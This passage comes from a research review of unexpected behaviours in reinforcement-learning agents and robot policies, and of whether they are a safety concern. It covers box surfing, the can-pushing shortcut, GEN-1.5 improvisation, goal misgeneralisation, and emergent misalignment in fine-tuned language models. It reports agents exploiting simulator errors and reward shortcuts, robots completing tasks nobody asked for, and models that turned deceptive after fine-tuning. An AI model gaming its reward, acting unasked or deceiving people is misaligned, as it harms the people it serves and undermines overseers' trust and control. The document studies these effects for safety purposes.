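The researchers expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Quanta Magazine reports that they had predicted hiding, chasing and building forts, but not the ride on a box, which they named "box surfing". The simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the floor, so if the agent holds the box it is standing on, the box moves too. A person on a crate can't move it across a room by pulling on its handles, so box surfing, unlike climbing a ramp, exploits an error in the simulator. The agents found other exploits, and some hiders fled the play area behind a shield of boxes.

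A variant of the game produced a clearer surprise, because the team recorded what it had expected. In this version, the seekers earned points and the hiders lost points whenever the seekers collected food. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes, which the researchers call "completely surprising".

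These agents started from random weights and had no demonstrations, so they could not have copied their strategies from an overlooked example. Ramp use and the trap are therefore good evidence that trial and error can produce new strategies from a single simple goal. The agents also needed varied scenes. When the team removed the walls but kept everything else random, only four stages appeared. With no walls, one agent per team, and the same number and shape of boxes in every game, only two stages appeared. The agents also needed enough play per update. Runs that used 8,000 or 16,000 samples per update, instead of the usual 64,000, never reached ramp defence.

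The team fine-tuned the agents on five other tests in the same simulated world to find out whether they could use their skills elsewhere. It compared these agents with agents that started from random weights and with agents pretrained to seek out unfamiliar situations.

| Test | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | slightly better than both |
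| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved behind a wall | slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | no better in the end than random weights, and slightly slower to learn |

The shelter result is the most revealing, because the agents had built shelters in millions of games. Yet on the two building tests, agents from the later stages did only about as well as agents from the first stage, which had not yet used tools. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* explains that the agents can move objects precisely in the game, but a little practice isn't enough for them to use this skill in other contexts. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network stores each skill together with the circumstances of the game, which makes the two hard to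 separate. An unexpected strategy may therefore be useless outside the setting that produced it.

### Pushing instead of grasping

Reinforcement learning can also give a robot policy behaviours that were absent from the demonstrations it learned from. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA on 1,000 demonstrations of a simulated task in which a robot had to move a can next to a pot, then trained it with reinforcement learning in 1,000 simulated scenes. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, moved it and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the robot sometimes just pushed the can to the pot. The paper named this behaviour "pushcut" and reported the same change in a task that involved placing one object beside another.

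The reward makes such a shortcut possible. An attempt earns 1 if the can ends up in the right place and 0 if it does not, however the robot moved it. The policy makes eight attempts from each starting scene, and the software rates each against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. A clumsy grasp that happens to knock the can into place counts as much as a perfect one. The pushing plausibly began this way, although Li and colleagues do not trace its origin.

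The researchers wanted the policy to find new strategies, though not this one in particular. They made its actions more random during practice and removed a common penalty for moving away from the original policy.

The same formula explains why practice could not produce a skill from nothing. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the average, so the policy has nothing to learn from. The table shows average success on five simulated tasks, including the can task.

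| Demonstrations per task | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

On a task in which the robot picks up two bottles, practice raised the success rate from 1.2% to 4.3% for a policy first trained on 100 demonstrations, and from 29.7% to 68.3% for one trained on 1,000. If attempts during practice succeeded as often as those in the tests, a group of eight would initially contain at least one success about 9% of the time with 100 demonstrations and 94% of the time with 1,000. Practice therefore mostly made more frequent what the policy could already do occasionally. Pushing a can is probably a variation on reaching for it rather than a wholly new skill.

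The abstract makes the larger claim that the policy found patterns beyond those in its previous training, but the evidence covers only the demonstrations of each task. OpenVLA had already learned from a large collection of robot recordings, which may well include pushing, and Li and colleagues do not report searching it. They also do not report how often the robot pushed, so it is unclear how much of the rise in success on the can task, from 28.1% to 61.2%, came from better grasps instead. They did not test either of the tasks in which pushing appeared on real robots, so it is also unclear whether the shortcut would work with real friction and a can that might tip over.

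*VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025) provides weaker evidence of the same effect. It reports that a policy completed Meta-World tasks in fewer steps after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone, perhaps because it had found better strategies than the demonstrators used. But the policy could also have finished sooner by hesitating less, without changing its strategy.

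### A banana for a brush

GEN-1.5, the robot model that learned short tasks from one demonstration, also improvised after fine-tuning. Generalist fine-tuned it on five minutes of recordings of people using a brush to sweep a block into a bowl. The company then gave the robot other objects instead of the brush, without written or spoken instructions.

The robot swept the block with a banana much as it would have with the brush. It had to grip an unfamiliar object, but the rest of the movement could stay nearly the same. With a dustpan, it instead got the pan under the block, lifted it and tipped the block into the bowl. The dustpan is the stronger example because sweeping and scooping require different contact between the tool and the block.

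Other fine-tuned versions also went beyond their recordings:

- One had learned to put a block into an open bowl, with a single step of fine-tuning. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the robot removed it first and sometimes put it back afterwards.
- Versions that had learned to put a single block into a single bowl sometimes sorted several blocks by colour or category.
- When a Lego brick stuck to the fingertips of one gripper, the robot pulled it off with the other.
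- A robot that had learned to turn a jar lid with one hand sometimes used both.

Removing the paper helped with the assigned task, but sorting the blocks was not part of that task. GEN-1.5's pretraining covered work in homes, warehouses and factories, where people often sort things and put covers back. The fine-tuned robot may have continued a familiar activity that suited the scene.

Generalist searched the text labels of 1,891,392 pretraining scenes for activities similar to the dustpan task, and reports that the closest ones bore little resemblance to it. As far as Generalist knows, the data contain no dustpan used in this way. The company makes a similar statement about removing paper from a bowl.

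As with π0.7's data, the labels may not mention relevant examples. A recording labelled "clean the kitchen floor" might show someone lifting crumbs with a dustpan and tipping them into a bin, which is nearly the same movement. The size of the dataset makes this problem worse. According to Generalist AI's November 2025 announcement, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, an earlier model already had 270,000 hours of recordings to train on. If GEN-1.5 used at least that much, the searched scenes would have to average more than eight and a half minutes each to cover it all. A label for a scene that long probably leaves out many individual movements. If the scenes were shorter, the search covered only part of the data.

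A search by movement or image would be more convincing. The company could look for any recording, whatever its label, in which a flat tool slides under an object and tips it out. Even if it found no dustpan, the skill would not be wholly new, since people also scoop with spatulas and shovels.

Generalist reports no success rates for these behaviours. The videos show that they happened, but not whether the robot scooped up the block in most attempts or only a few.

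### Retrying after a failed grasp

*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives informal evidence of another unplanned behaviour. In it, an engineering student describes six weeks of training a VLA for a Stanford competition in household tasks. After training on 22 tasks, the robot would back up, reorient itself and try again when it missed an object. It also changed its angle and retried after hitting a door frame. The student writes that none of the demonstrations contained such behaviour, but does not say how anyone checked or how often the robot did it. The robot was not very capable overall, and the team's final score was 1.78%.

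A robot may not need a separate skill to retry a failed grasp. After a miss, the camera again shows a gripper near an object, much as it did before the attempt, so a policy that chooses its movements from current images might start the usual approach again. This doesn't explain as easily why a robot would back away first, but it may have learned to do so from the small corrections that operators often make and nobody labels as retries. RoboTTT, by contrast, had already trained on recordings of people correcting its mistakes when it retried a missed screw.

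The student attributes the retrying to the variety of the training tasks. That could be right, but the post doesn't report whether policies trained on a single task also retried. Without that comparison, the observation is weak evidence about the cause, though it is a reason to run an experiment.

### Narrow training and narrow fine-tuning

None of these systems showed an unrelated skill after learning only from demonstrations of one narrow task. The hide-and-seek agents had a single goal, but they learned by trial and error in varied scenes against opponents that kept changing. The robot policies had all trained on a wider range of tasks, before or instead of narrow fine-tuning.

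| Behaviour | Broader training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Using ramps, trapping seekers | none | new strategy found through reward |
| Box surfing | none | simulator exploit |
| Pushing a can | recordings of many robot tasks | variation on a demonstrated movement, found through reward |
| Sweeping with a banana | eight months of pretraining on physical activity | familiar movement with a new object |
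| Lifting a block with a dustpan | the same | recombination or an overlooked example |
| Removing paper, sorting blocks | the same | familiar activities that resurfaced |
| Retrying | 22 household tasks | repeated use of a familiar approach |

These explanations are judgements, and further searches of the training data could change several of them. But the table makes it less plausible that GEN-1.5 learned to use a dustpan from five minutes of sweeping, as people often assume. Pretraining probably supplied most of the movements, and the fine-tuning specified the goal.

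Generalist reports that improvisation becomes stronger with fewer steps of fine-tuning, which gives some support for this. If the narrow fine-tuning data had taught the improvised skills, more training on that data should have strengthened them. The company's explanation is that a lightly tuned model stays closer to its pretraining and can draw on more behaviours.

An experiment by Li and colleagues also suggests that narrow imitation can erase abilities. They started with a policy that had learned from one demonstration per task, then trained it further on nine tasks from a group of ten. Success on the tenth task usually fell, often to zero, when this further training used imitation, but rose in all nine cases they show when it used reinforcement learning. For example, reinforcement learning raised success at picking up a bowl from between a plate and a small dish from 43.3% to 71.8%. The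 starting policy had apparently also learned from one demonstration of the tenth task, so the experiment measures how well the policy kept and extended a weak ability, not how well it did a completely new task.

A direct test of where GEN-1.5's improvisation came from would compare three models trained on the same five minutes of sweeping: one with no pretraining, one with the full pretraining, and one with the full pretraining minus any cleaning or scooping. The first would probably fail even to sweep. The third would be more informative, because if it used the dustpan successfully, that would be much harder to explain by an overlooked example in the pretraining data. Generalist does not report this comparison.

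### Sudden abilities in language models

The dispute over whether new capabilities can be predicted began earlier, in research on language models. Wei and colleagues (2022), quoted in *Emergence* (2025), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They documented over 100 such abilities, according to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025). For instance, the ability to do arithmetic from a few examples appeared at about 13 billion weights, while smaller models did little better than guess. Researchers already had formulas that predicted a model's average error from its size and data, but *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that these had not predicted the sharp rises in accuracy.

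Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of a correct answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The score seems to jump although the underlying ability improves steadily. When the researchers used measures that reflect partial improvement, most of the jumps became smooth curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that they also allowed that some genuine jumps could exist.

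Later work has found possible examples of sudden gains in ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a study by Du and colleagues, who compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On certain tasks, an ability appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* also argues that some changes in small models are abrupt. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still calls the suddenness of such abilities contested.

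Even a real threshold may not help developers much in advance. They can measure the loss during training, but they learn where the threshold lies only after some model has crossed it.

The scoring argument applies directly to robots, because steady gains on each step can look like a sudden jump in success on a long task. A developer who tracks each step can anticipate that jump. But the argument doesn't explain why a robot switches from sweeping to scooping, which is a change of method rather than a higher score. Developers also can't choose a smoother measure for an ability they haven't thought of.

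Part of the confusion comes from the word "emergent". *Large Language Models and Emergence* points out that some researchers use it for any ability that a model was not explicitly trained to have, whether or not it appeared suddenly. GEN-1.5's improvisation is emergent in this looser sense. Generalist says the improvisation is more frequent and sophisticated than in its previous model, GEN-1, but gives no measurements, so it is unclear whether it appeared suddenly or developed gradually.

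### What robot scaling studies predict

Robot developers now fit scaling laws of their own, which are formulas that relate performance to the amount of data or computing. For GEN-0, Generalist AI fitted the error on a task after fine-tuning to the size of the pretraining dataset:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^*α*

*D* is the number of recorded movements in pretraining, and *D*c and *α* are constants fitted for each set of tasks. *L* measures how far the policy's next actions are from those a person took. If *α* were 0.1, doubling the data would reduce *L* by about 7%, and ten times as much data would reduce it by about 21%. The company uses such curves to estimate how much data a customer's task, such as sorting and hanging clothes, will need.

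More pretraining reduced the error on all 16 sets of tasks the company tested. It also raised average success on real robots, in trials that hid which model was in control. This is useful evidence that broad data help, though it comes from the developer. But the formula predicts an average for tasks that someone has already chosen, and doesn't show what else a robot might do.

The error can even be misleading. If the recording shows a person sweeping with a brush, a robot that scoops up the block instead has a high error, however well the scooping works. A useless policy can also have a low error. The LessWrong post describes a robot that predicted recorded actions well but mostly jittered in place when it had to act. It had learned to continue whatever movement its joints were already making, but not to start one. The team fixed this by often hiding the joint positions during training.

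Generalist AI also reports a "phase transition" in GEN-0. Models with 1 billion weights stopped improving with more data, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company measured this with prediction error, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it. However, the announcement includes no model between 1 and 6 billion weights, so the change could be gradual. The reported transition is also in how much data a model can absorb, and the company doesn't identify a skill that suddenly appeared.

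A second company found a similar overall trend. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Guo, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2.6 to 10.5 billion weights on over 100,000 hours of movements that people recorded with handheld grippers. According to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*, the team varied the amount of training data from 12.5% to 100% of the total. More data and larger models reduced the prediction error, but with limited data, performance began to decline late in training. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* also reports that stronger pretraining led to higher success rates on real robots in unfamiliar places. After fine-tuning on less than ten hours of data per task on average, the model succeeded in 75% of attempts at four difficult tasks, compared with 40% for π0.5. These results make average success somewhat more predictable, at least for this company's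 models, but they do not help predict which new strategies a robot will use.

The choice of measure also affects how well performance can be predicted. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) used small training runs of agents in two simulated games to predict the results of runs with up to about 100 times as much computing. Elo ratings were much more predictable than average reward.

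Baker and colleagues note that a team's reward in hide-and-seek doesn't necessarily change when the team discovers a new skill. They also measured how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. These measurements changed clearly when agents began building forts and using ramps. Box surfing, however, only slightly increased box movement, so a developer who watched only the graphs could easily have missed it.

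Direct testing can find some of these behaviours. Generalist discovered GEN-1.5's use of the dustpan by replacing the brush with other objects. Developers could test more systematically by writing down what they expect, varying the tools and obstacles, and recording every departure from the demonstrated method. That would give them the rate of each behaviour instead of selected videos, but only in situations they thought to test.

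## Whether unexpected capabilities are a safety concern

When a robot scoops up a block with a dustpan without being shown how, the result is useful, but a developer who did not foresee it might also fail to foresee something harmful. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* concludes from the robot that retried its failed grasps that harmful behaviours can appear without warning, as this helpful one did. The student's team noticed the retrying only when it watched test runs.

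That is a reason to look for harmful behaviours, not evidence that they exist. A complete argument for concern needs five claims:

1. Training gives robots skills beyond the tasks they practised.
2. Developers can't list these skills in advance.
3. Some of the skills could cause harm.
4. Something would lead a robot to use a harmful skill, such as a user's request, a misread instruction or the pursuit of reward.
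5. Tests of the intended tasks would not reveal the problem.

The conclusion follows only if all five are true of the same robot, and so far the evidence for them comes from different systems.

### Why developers can't list every skill

Robots can clearly do some tasks they were not trained on. Physical Intelligence reports 60% to 80% success for π0.7 on untrained tasks and new pairings of task and robot, and π0.5 had a 24% success rate on the new tasks in AGNOSTOS. Most of this ability probably comes from recombining familiar movements. This is still a safety concern, because a robot can cause a household accident with familiar movements alone, by pouring the wrong liquid or putting something down in the wrong place.

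A complete list is impractical because there are too many combinations. Suppose a household robot knows 20 kinds of movement and works in a home with 300 movable objects and 100 places to put them. That makes 600,000 combinations of movement, object and place. Even if only one in a hundred made sense, 6,000 would remain.

In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, a position paper with no experiments of its own, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to write down every common-sense rule a generalist robot would need, such as not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy or not leaving a blanket on a heater. They also ask what it means for a situation to lie outside the training data when those data include much of the internet.

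However, developers can set bounds without listing every skill a robot might learn. An arm that can lift at most 3 kg cannot throw heavy furniture, no matter how much it is trained. Developers can also list harmful outcomes, such as fires and poisoning, instead of the skills that lead to them. Such bounds work well when the harm depends on the robot's strength or speed, but less well when it depends on what an object is, because the robot then has to recognise the danger.

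### Safe training and hazardous tasks

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies that learn only safe tasks can also carry out hazardous ones. Their simulated benchmark pairs safe tasks with hazardous ones. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or a power socket. Both tasks in a pair require similar movements in the same setting, so a policy that can do one should be physically able to do the other.

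The team fine-tuned four VLAs on the safe versions of ten tasks and tested them early and late in training. As the models improved at the safe versions, they also improved at the hazardous ones, although their fine-tuning had included no hazardous instructions. On a pouring task, π0's success rate rose from 0% to 24% in the safe version and from 0% to 18% in the version that endangered electronics. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with π0 on a real Franka arm.

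A robot may also have a low success rate on a hazardous task because it is clumsy, so the benchmark records how far each attempt gets. An attempt begins when the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object. The robot commits when it reaches a position from which the harm is nearly irreversible, and it succeeds when it completes the harmful task. For example, a robot has committed if it pours liquid towards a laptop but misses, but not if it approaches and withdraws.

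This experiment is good evidence that skills can transfer to harmful tasks as well as useful ones. But the hazards were predictable, since anyone who teaches a robot to insert objects could foresee that it might insert one into a power socket. The harmful act was also part of the instructions, so the experiment does not show a robot finding a harmful method that nobody requested.

### What could lead a robot to use a harmful skill

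A user might ask a robot to do something harmful. Sinha and colleagues expect more opportunities for misuse as robots gain skills, because a robot that follows instructions in ordinary language may also follow dangerous ones. Some users would give such instructions only to test the robot's limits, while others would intend damage.

A robot may also act without a valid request. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six fine-tuned policies in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. Each test used the same 200 starting arrangements of the objects. The table shows how often the robot completed one of the ten tasks when the instruction was empty.

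| Policy | Completed a task with no instruction |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 (the team's fine-tuned version) | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 56.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA's version) | 43.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% |

All six policies started moving in every attempt. SmolVLA rarely finished anything, but it touched the stove first in 198 of its 200 attempts. When the two GR00T versions were given impossible requests, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red", they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of those attempts.

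The training data is probably the cause. Every demonstration pairs an instruction with a movement, and some developers delete the moments when the robot stands still, so the policy never receives an example of waiting. The instruction affects which task the robot does but not whether it starts. When the team gave the GR00T versions a valid instruction for a different task in the same scene, the robot completed that task in 92% and 96% of attempts.

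One of three remedies Jang and colleagues tried was adding the words "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction. This stopped none of the policies, and three of them completed even more unrequested tasks. A better method compares the first chunk of movement for the given instruction with the first chunk for an empty instruction, and holds the robot still if the difference is below a threshold. 95% of the differences caused by random noise fall below this threshold.

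For five policies, this check kept the robot still in at least 96% of attempts with empty or meaningless instructions and wrongly blocked at most 5% of valid instructions. With π0.5, however, it blocked 22% of valid instructions and let through 34% of attempts with the nonsense instruction "xxx".

The third remedy was to fine-tune GR00T on examples of holding still. The resulting policies never completed a task after an empty or meaningless instruction, though their arms often drifted. When the instruction named an absent object, they still completed a task in 66% to 70% of attempts. They had apparently learned to recognise sentences that do not resemble tasks, but could not recognise when a task was impossible.

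The policies had trained on all the tasks they completed, so this experiment is not evidence of unexpected skills. It does show that a policy can use a skill without being asked to, as GEN-1.5 also did when it sorted blocks. The policies had been fine-tuned on a small set of tasks, and a more broadly trained robot might behave differently.

Training a robot to maximize reward can also produce unexpected behavior. In the can-moving task, reinforcement learning led a robot to push the can instead of grasping it. If the can were an open cup of coffee and the reward depended only on where the cup ended up, training would reinforce the push even if it spilled the coffee. Developers may catch such shortcuts during training if they watch how the robot succeeds as well as how often.

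### When the skill transfers but the goal does not

Whether an unexpected skill is harmful depends on what the robot does with it, so a developer has to consider the robot's capabilities and goals separately. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's capabilities can carry over to a new situation even when its intended goal does not.

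The best-known experiment in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for the coin and none for anything else. During training, the levels varied but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

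In training, "reach the coin" and "go to the right" had always led to the same reward. The reward therefore gave the agent no reason to learn the intended goal instead of the other one, which was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. To distinguish it from ordinary failure, they compare two explanations of the agent's behaviour *τ*:

*p*(*τ* | the agent pursues some goal) > *p*(*τ* | the agent follows a policy without a goal)

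If the agent earns little reward and this inequality holds on average, its behaviour looks purposeful but is directed at the wrong goal. An agent that falls into every pit, by contrast, has lost its capability. "Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent wants anything.

The same thing happened in other games. In one, an agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening them. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the team reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

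More training variety helps only if it separates the two goals. Training on thousands of different CoinRun levels did not help, because the coin was always in the same place. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

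This remedy is easy to apply if the developer knows what to vary. Many things occur together in household data, such as dirty cups and sinks, so a robot may learn "cups go in the sink" when the intended goal is "clean up". π0.5's difficulty with reversed instructions may be an example. The model learned by imitation instead of from rewards, but in both cases the training data fit more than one goal.

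Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal could be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach much worse outcomes. The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal, but it needed only familiar skills to do so. GEN-1.5 used a dustpan in a new way to achieve the right goal. A robot with both new skills and a wrong goal would be more worrying than either, but no robot experiment discussed so far clearly shows both.

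### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on one task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code that users had not asked for. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

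Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The change therefore depended on the context of the code as well as its flaws.

Later studies dispute how broad and robust the effect is. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could largely predict which questions would produce harmful answers. Answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation (an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset). This makes the effect look more like ordinary generalisation than a sudden change of character.

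Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier studies had reported that a little further training could quickly reverse the misalignment, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when the team controlled for answer length.

The evidence closest to robotics comes from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026). Gulati and Raval fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. They then asked it questions about unrelated pictures, and another AI model rated the worst of its three answers to each question from 0 (harmless) to 100.

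| Test | Average harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| Original model, questions with pictures | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned model, questions with pictures | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuned model, text-only questions | 41.2 |

Taking the worst of three answers raises the scores, although the paper reports the same trends with averaged scores. Replacing 90% of the harmful examples with harmless ones still gave a score of 39.12 ± 1.51. The paper gives the same figures for a condition with only harmful examples and fewer adjustable weights, so one may be a copying error.

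This result is relevant because π0.7's larger network also started as Gemma 3. But Gulati and Raval measured written answers, and training a VLA changes the weights again so that the model produces movements. No published experiment appears to have tested for emergent misalignment in a VLA's actions, so extending the result from language models to robots is an inference. That inference is somewhat stronger for a planner that writes instructions for the robot, since harmful text from the planner could lead directly to harmful movement.

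Researchers could test the inference in simulation by fine-tuning a VLA on demonstrations with one careless habit, such as leaving knives at the edge of a table, and then checking whether it also handles hot pans or glass carelessly. They could compare it with a second VLA, fine-tuned to place harmless objects in the same positions, to see whether any new carelessness came from the danger in the demonstrations or just from the movement.

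### Reasons for doubt

Untrained skills are still short and unreliable. GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts after one demonstration, and Generalist describes skills learned this way as more brittle than those learned by fine-tuning. Because the chance of failure grows with each step, such a robot is very unlikely to carry out an elaborate, unintended plan.

Many accidents need only one step, though, such as putting a phone on a hot cooktop. Rare events also add up across many robots. If 10,000 robots each did 50 tasks a day and one task in 100,000 ended in a harmful improvisation, there would be five such events a day. Developers are trying hardest to remove unreliability, so it will offer less protection as robots improve.

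Sceptics can also point out that most untrained skills appear only with a demonstration, a coach or carefully worded instructions. This makes a robot less likely to show a new skill unprompted, but it does not prevent misuse. S1 attempted new tasks from a single video, and a user could film a dangerous task as easily as a harmless one. The skill would then be new to the robot, but the user would have chosen the goal, so the developer would have to decide whether the robot should have refused.

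Another doubt is whether unexpected capabilities should be the priority, since ordinary clumsiness may injure far more people. The robot in the LessWrong post, for example, sometimes collided with door frames. Its policy at first made a new plan at every time step, and sometimes began to treat the door as closed when the robot was halfway through. When the team had the robot carry out 50 commands in a row before using a new image, its success at navigation rose from about 30% to 100%. But the robot then moved for about two seconds at a time without reacting to anything new, such as a child stepping in front of it.

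The available accident records also point to ordinary hazards. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots that struck a worker, often during maintenance. These figures support strict rules for industrial machines, but they provide little evidence about learned policies in homes because they predate VLAs.

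Almost no comparable data exist for the newer robots. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes reports of accidents caused by AI in the physical world as scarce, and argues that developers should not wait for them. Few such robots have worked unsupervised among the public, so the scarcity of reports is not evidence that they are safe.

An unexpected skill can also make a robot's clumsiness more harmful. Backing up and trying again is useful after a robot hits a door frame, but if it has hit someone's leg, the same behaviour causes a second collision.

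### What physical limits can prevent

Limits on force, speed and reach are the best answer to fears of a violent or uncontrollable robot, because a separate controller can enforce them whatever the policy has learned. One common safeguard stops the robot before an approaching person can reach it. In simplified form, the robot must begin to stop when the person is still at least this far away:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + safety margin

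Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1 m/s, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 0.64 m in that time, while the robot covers 0.10 m before it starts braking and 0.15 m while braking. Adding a margin of 0.20 m gives a minimum distance of 1.09 m. The formula does not depend on the task, so the calculation is the same whether the robot is folding a shirt or doing something its developers did not anticipate.

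But the limits do not prevent every harm a robot can cause while moving slowly and gently. The controller will not stop the robot from mixing bleach with ammonia, and a fire on the cooktop may start after the robot has left the room. Sinha and colleagues call avoiding such harms semantic safety, because it depends on the meaning of objects as well as their positions. They add that these harms often take longer to appear than those from a collision.

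A safe limit on contact force also depends on what touches the person. A push that is harmless with a padded gripper can cause a serious cut if the robot has picked up a knife. The sceptical case is therefore strong for collisions but weaker for harms that depend on which objects the robot picks up or where it leaves them.

### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

Robot safety assessment usually begins with a description of the job. For industrial robots, the main international standard is ISO 10218, with one part for the robots themselves and another for their applications. It follows the general method for assessing machinery:

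1. The engineer defines the machine's limits, including its intended use, the space it needs and any reasonably foreseeable misuse.
2. The engineer identifies the hazards within those limits.
3. For each hazard, the engineer estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is.
4. If the risk is too high, the engineer changes the design first, then adds guards or other protection, and finally adds warnings for users.

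Foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but that could result from predictable human behaviour, such as a worker reaching past a guard to free a jammed part.

Revised versions of both parts of the standard came out in February 2025. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, a newsletter article, calls this the first major overhaul in 14 years. The revision incorporated most of an earlier document on limiting force and keeping robots away from people. It also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can work safely beside a robot depends on the application, such as whether its arm is handling a foam block or a blade.

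This change suits robots whose risks depend on the objects they handle, but the engineer still has to know the application. The assessment can miss an unlisted skill, such as using a dustpan in a way nobody predicted, because misuse is defined as something people do.

An engineer could deal with this by assuming that the robot may put any object it can lift anywhere it can reach. In a factory, the engineer can then keep dangerous objects out of the robot's workspace. That isn't practical in a kitchen, because the robot needs access to the knives and the stove to be useful. ISO 10218 also doesn't cover homes. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, and HazardArena drew on it for its hazard categories.

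### The EU's rules on self-evolving behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a directive from 2006 and contains several rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour":

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable, when the machine goes on sale, as an intended evolution of its behaviour.
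- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- An independent body must assess machine-learning systems with such behaviour if they perform a safety function, such as stopping the machine when a person approaches.

Each rule may leave a gap for unexpected skills. A skill that nobody predicted is not part of an intended evolution. The requirement for an independent assessment depends on whether the system performs a safety function, so a VLA that folds laundry may not need one if a separate conventional controller stops the arm near people, even though the VLA decides which objects the robot picks up.

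The rule about the defined task is the most relevant to unlisted skills. If the manufacturer defines the task as "fold shirts", a robot that starts sorting cutlery has clearly gone beyond it, but almost anything could count as part of "do household chores". Manufacturers of general-purpose robots have a commercial reason to prefer the broader definition.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is also uncertain which robots the rules cover. A robot that continues to train in a customer's home would presumably qualify. GEN-1.5 is harder to classify because it can learn from a demonstration without changing its weights. A regulator who checked only for changes in weights would miss this kind of learning.

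### What developers test

Google DeepMind combines several layers of protection in its robots. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes models that reason about safety before they act, conventional systems that avoid collisions, and automated tests that search for weaknesses. The company's *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduces the ASIMOV benchmark for common-sense dangers and proposes "robot constitutions", sets of safety rules in ordinary language.

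Jindal and colleagues at the company and Princeton University then developed ASIMOV-2.0. They based its accident scenarios on reports from about 100 American hospitals, which record around 500,000 injuries a year. The benchmark has three parts:

| Part | Material | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios | identify the likely injury and judge whether an action would help |
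| Video | 287 generated videos | recognise danger and find the last moment to prevent an injury |
| Constraints | 164 images, each with a rule | point only at objects or places that the rule allows |

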